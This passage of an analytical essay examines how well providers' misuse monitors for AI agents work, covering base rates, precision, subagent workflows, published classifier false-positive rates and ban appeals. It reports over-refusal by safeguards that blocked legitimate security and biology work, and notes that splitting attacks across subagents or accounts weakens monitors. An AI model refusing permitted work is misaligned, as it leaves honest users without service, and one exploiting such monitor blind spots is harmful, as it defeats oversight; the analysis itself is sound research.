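Monitor A mostly detects whether subagents were used. If researchers compared attacks that used ten subagents with benign work that used none, Monitor A would appear to catch 90% of attacks with 18% false positives. Monitor B would catch 58% with 6% false positives, a smaller gap, so Monitor A would look better. Within each row, however, Monitor A is almost useless and Monitor B is clearly better.

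With 200 pairs for each combination of tool and delegation setting, the margin of error on the gap between recall and false-positive rate would be at most about 10 percentage points. Testing three tools in three settings would require 1,800 pairs, or 3,600 runs. This sample would be large enough to identify a monitor like A, but not to measure very low false-positive rates within each combination.

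People playing intruders in a laboratory may be more or less careful than real intruders. A provider could get closer to real behaviour by using records it already has. Anthropic, for instance, could match the accounts it banned with those of approved penetration testers by technique and tool, then test whether a monitor can still tell the two groups apart. Approved testers' work is confidential, so the company would probably have to run the comparison itself and publish only the totals.

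Real records would also show how often honest users work in coordinated groups, which no laboratory can establish. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* calls this frequency decisive when a provider can't link accounts, because an attack stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive group of ordinary users. The paper includes a script that providers can use to measure it in their own logs.

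## Whether a signal stays useful when misuse is rare

A monitor could pass the fairest of these tests and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags in real use, because attacks are much rarer in real traffic than in tests. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge this difference between misuse benchmarks and the real world.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the classic account of this problem in computer security, starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is.

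Axelsson then considers a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, including ten from each of two break-ins. Even if an alarm flagged all 20 of those records and only one in 100,000 harmless ones, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, 98% would be false. Recall matters much less. With the false alarm rate at one in 100,000, lowering recall from 100% to 70% reduces the share of true alarms only from about 66% to 58%.

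### One million workflows

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 agent workflows (0.01%) are malicious. No provider has published the real rate. Suppose also that a monitor has a recall of 65.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.47%, as Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor did in its harder test. The researchers measured recall per attack campaign and false positives per conversation, so applying both rates to workflows is a simplification.

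With r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate,

precision = rb ÷ [rb + f(1 − b)].

The monitor flags about 66 malicious workflows and 14,700 benign ones, so its precision is about 0.45%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be rb ÷ (1 − b), where r is the monitor's recall and b is the share of workflows that are malicious. That works out to about 0.0066%, or one benign workflow in 15,000, compared with this monitor's rate of one in 68.

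The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate.

| Share of workflows that are malicious | Precision | Honest workflows flagged for each malicious one flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 31% | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 22 |
| 0.01% | 0.45% | 223 |

Brown and colleagues' test has one harmful conversation for every 100 benign ones, which is close to the second row. Many other tests are nearer the first row or above it. Pramod and colleagues compare monitors at a limit of 10% false positives. In the last row, that limit would allow 99,990 false alarms when there are only 100 attackers to find.

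A provider could try to raise the base rate by monitoring only security work, but the benefit depends on whether the monitor can tell attackers from honest security testers. If all 100 malicious workflows were among 20,000 that involve security, the base rate there would be 0.5%, and the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 18%. The false-positive rate might be higher for security work, however. If the monitor's 14,700 false alarms all came from security work, narrowing the search would remove none of them, and precision would still be 0.45%.

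False alarms also make real ones harder to notice. Axelsson thought people would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time, but had to rely on studies of power stations and factories because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers offers some direct evidence. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more ordinary approval requests. Trained analysts might do better, though in this example they would have to read about 220 harmless cases for each real one.

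### More subagents, more false alarms

Splitting a job among subagents makes a false flag more likely if the provider checks each subagent separately. Suppose each check wrongly flags 0.4% of honest subagents, the rate Anthropic reported for single actions in auto mode. If the errors are independent, the chance that an honest workflow with 50 subagents gets at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − 0.004)⁵⁰, or about 18%. The chance would be 0.4% if one agent did the same job, so a user's risk could rise 45-fold because a coding tool's default setting splits the job. Keeping the rate for the whole workflow at 1% would require each check to wrongly flag only about 0.02% of honest subagents.

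Small error rates do seem to add up in practice. At the software company Gusto, auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, but if each session had 26 independent checks with an error rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a mistaken block.

As in the login-page example, the extra checks catch more attackers but make each flag on a workflow weaker evidence of misuse. If a check flags 5% of malicious subagents and 0.4% of honest ones, a flag on one subagent has a likelihood ratio of 12.5. Flagging a workflow of 50 subagents whenever at least one looks suspicious would flag 92% of malicious workflows and 18% of honest ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 5.

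Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since subagents in one workflow often share a subject and instructions. The share of honest workflows with at least one false flag could range from 0.4%, if the monitor always flags all 50 subagents or none, to 20%, if no workflow gets more than one false flag.

When false flags overlap in the same workflows, they affect fewer people, but those people get flagged repeatedly. Suppose 2% of honest workflows involve security, and the monitor wrongly flags 20% of the subagents in those workflows and none in the others. The average false-positive rate is still 0.4%. This table compares that case with independent errors, for honest workflows of 50 subagents.

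| Rule for flagging a workflow | Flagged if errors are independent | Flagged if errors affect only security work |
|---|---|---|
| At least one subagent looks suspicious | 18% | 2% |
| At least three subagents look suspicious | 0.1% | 2% |

The second rule collects the results for all the subagents, then scores the workflow as a whole and makes one decision. This removes nearly all the false alarms caused by chance but barely helps the security testers, who get flagged nearly every time under either rule. To help them, the provider would have to set the threshold using complete, honest security workflows of similar size.

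### Combining weak signals

No single signal described so far is likely to overcome a base rate of 0.01%, but several together might. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds, the ratio of malicious to benign cases:

odds after the signals = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

Each LR is the likelihood ratio of one signal, and the formula holds if the signals are independent among malicious workflows and among benign ones. The odds of misuse start at 1 to 9,999. A flag from the monitor in the example has a likelihood ratio of 65.8 ÷ 1.47, or about 45, which raises the odds to 1 to 223.

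We can now add three invented signals, each present in half of malicious workflows and 5% of benign ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 10.

| Evidence required | Malicious workflows left | Benign workflows left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's flag | 66 | 14,700 | 0.45% |
| Flag and one more signal | 33 | 735 | 4.3% |
| Flag and two more | 16 | 37 | 31% |
| Flag and all three | 8 | 2 | 82% |

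Precision rises quickly as more signals are required before flagging a user, but requiring all of them misses 92 of the 100 attackers. A better method adds up the evidence and counts a missing signal as slight evidence that the user is legitimate, with a likelihood ratio of 0.53 here. The provider still has to give up some recall to gain precision.

The gain shrinks when the signals are correlated. Suppose the monitor's false alarms are mostly about security tests, and 40% of the honest workflows it flags also show the next signal, compared with 5% of all honest workflows. Among flagged workflows, that signal's likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25. Precision rises from 0.45% to 0.56%, but a provider that used the ratio for all workflows, 10, would wrongly calculate 4.3%. Much of the evidence about agents could overlap this way, because a single penetration test can involve suspicious wording,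 stored credentials and access to several machines.

Some evidence suggests that less correlated monitors work better together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic's filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers combined a separate model that reads the conversation with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. This combination let fewer known jailbreaks through than a pair of separate models did when every system was set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. The probe's and the model's scores were also less correlated than those of the two separate models. The researchers measured that correlation only on jailbreak attempts, so it isn't known whether the probe and the model also make different mistakes about honest users.

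Likelihood ratios also go out of date as honest users adopt methods that were once much more common among attackers. If 60% of attackers and 2% of honest users run many agents at once, this behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 30. If the honest share grows to 30%, the ratio falls to 2. A monitor that still used 30 would overstate the odds of misuse 15-fold, so a workflow with a 9% chance of being malicious would appear to have a 60% chance. Providers therefore need to keep measuring ordinary traffic, even if attackers' behaviour stays the same.

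### What companies have published

Anthropic has published several figures from real use, though they count different things.

| System | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 0.38% | Additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | 0.05% | Queries flagged |
| Claude Code auto mode, 2026 | 0.4% | Benign actions blocked |
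| Fable 5 limits on developing frontier AI, 2026 | About 0.03% | Traffic affected, as estimated by Anthropic |
| Fable 5 cyber, biology and chemistry safeguards, 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions in which the safeguards sent a request to a weaker model |

The first figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and amounts to about 19 conversations. The newer system's 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers recorded decisions without blocking anyone. The 0.05% is a flag rate, so some of the flags may have been correct. But when misuse is rare, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, so this is good evidence that a filter can raise very few false alarms in ordinary use.

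The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement, because the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of it. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but were easier to break and took more compute to run.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.05% would be too high in the example. With the same recall of 65.8%, a monitor would wrongly flag about 500 workflows and correctly flag 66, for a precision of 12%. No one has shown that a monitor for split jobs can reach both rates. The weapons filter judges one exchange at a time, within a narrow set of subjects, and a workflow may contain hundreds of exchanges. If each exchange independently had a 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged, a legitimate workflow of 100 exchanges would have about a 5% chance of at least one flag.

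Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the figure for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, as the share of sessions in which the fallback triggers. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK calls it a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but it also includes sessions in which the fallback triggered correctly. In testing, the same practitioner found that legitimate security prompts were blocked significantly more often than that. This is plausible because the figure is an average over all sessions, many of which have nothing to do with security.

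Anthropic chose to accept many of these false alarms. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that classifiers block even though they are probably benign, and says this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Kelly, in a post for the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic as expecting about 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session with Fable 5.1. Kelly calls these false positives, but part of the drop may come from a policy change that allows the new model to look for software vulnerabilities.

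Policy determines what counts as an error. Anthropic defines a false positive in biology as a block on content outside the restricted topics. Virology was still restricted after the August update, so a filter could block every honest virologist without adding to its false-positive rate. The same applies to penetration testing, which Anthropic classed as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block until the company could limit access to "known good actors". A low published rate may therefore be a poor guide to how often an honest tester will be blocked.

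### Matching the response to the evidence

A flag with 0.45% precision could justify another automated check, but it would not justify a ban. The precision needed for a given response depends on how many honest people a provider is willing to subject to it in order to act on one attacker. If that number is k, the required precision is 1 ÷ (1 + k). The values of k below are only illustrations.

| Response | k | Precision needed | Cost to an honest user |
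|---|---|---|---|
| Silent logging | 10,000 | 0.01% | Some loss of privacy |
| Second automated review | 1,000 | 0.1% | A short delay |
| Request for verification | 50 | 2% | Time and disclosure, or a dead end for someone without proof |
| Human review | 20 | 5% | A stranger reads the work, and the job may have to wait |
| Refusal | 3 | 25% | The job fails or continues on a weaker model |
| Ban | 1/9 | 90% | Loss of the account |

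The monitor in the example flags 223 honest workflows for each malicious one, so by these values its flags could justify only logging and a second automated review. Logging needs so little precision that a provider may decide to log everyone. Forrester reports that Anthropic requires all traffic for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be retained for 30 days. This policy doesn't require a suspicious signal, but it reduces every user's privacy.

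Reviewing in stages makes weak flags much more useful. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Suppose a second review in the example keeps 80% of the malicious workflows and 2% of the benign ones. About 53 malicious and 294 benign workflows would remain, for a precision of 15%. The provider could then ask those users for verification. If 60% of the honest users and 2% of the attackers passed, as in the earlier invented example, people would have 52 malicious and 118 benign workflows left to review. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 57 hours, compared with more than 4,900 hours to read everything the monitor flagged.

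The calculation assumes that the second review makes different mistakes from the monitor. If the review used a similar model to read the same text, it might confirm most of the false alarms. It would do better with new evidence, such as the rest of the workflow or a signed permission from the target's owner.

A provider can also reduce the harm from a mistaken refusal. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to a weaker Claude model, so an honest programmer can usually keep working, although the weaker model might also be good enough for an attacker's easier subtasks. It also helps to tell users about a restriction, because a user who doesn't know about it may waste hours on bad answers and has no reason to appeal. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 at first limited help with developing frontier AI without informing users. Anthropic later apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible, while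 warning that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers.

### Who bears the errors

False alarms waste honest users' time, intrude on their privacy and sometimes block their access. Security testers, biologists and people whose tools create many subagents suffer more of this harm than the average user does. Missed attacks mainly hurt people outside the service, such as the owner of the servers in the running example, who may not be a customer and can't appeal to the provider. The provider loses some revenue and goodwill when it blocks honest users and risks its reputation when it misses an attack, but these losses are a poor basis for setting the threshold because they don't reflect the harm to others.

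The published figures include appeals only for bans. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. These totals don't give the missing base rate, because Anthropic doesn't say how many workflows were malicious, and it also bans accounts for other reasons, such as signing up from an unsupported location.

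Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 10.6% of the number appealed. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans for the second half of 2024, or 4.2%. The rate may have risen because more bans were wrong, reviewers became more lenient, or more people with good cases appealed.

Successful appeals equaled about 0.4% of bans in the first half of 2026, but the share of bans that were wrong could be higher, because the number of appeals was only 3.5% of the number of bans. Some honest users may have given up or opened another account, while many people who broke the rules had little reason to appeal. To estimate how many bans are wrong, Anthropic could have independent reviewers examine a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed, and publish the results separately for each ban reason.
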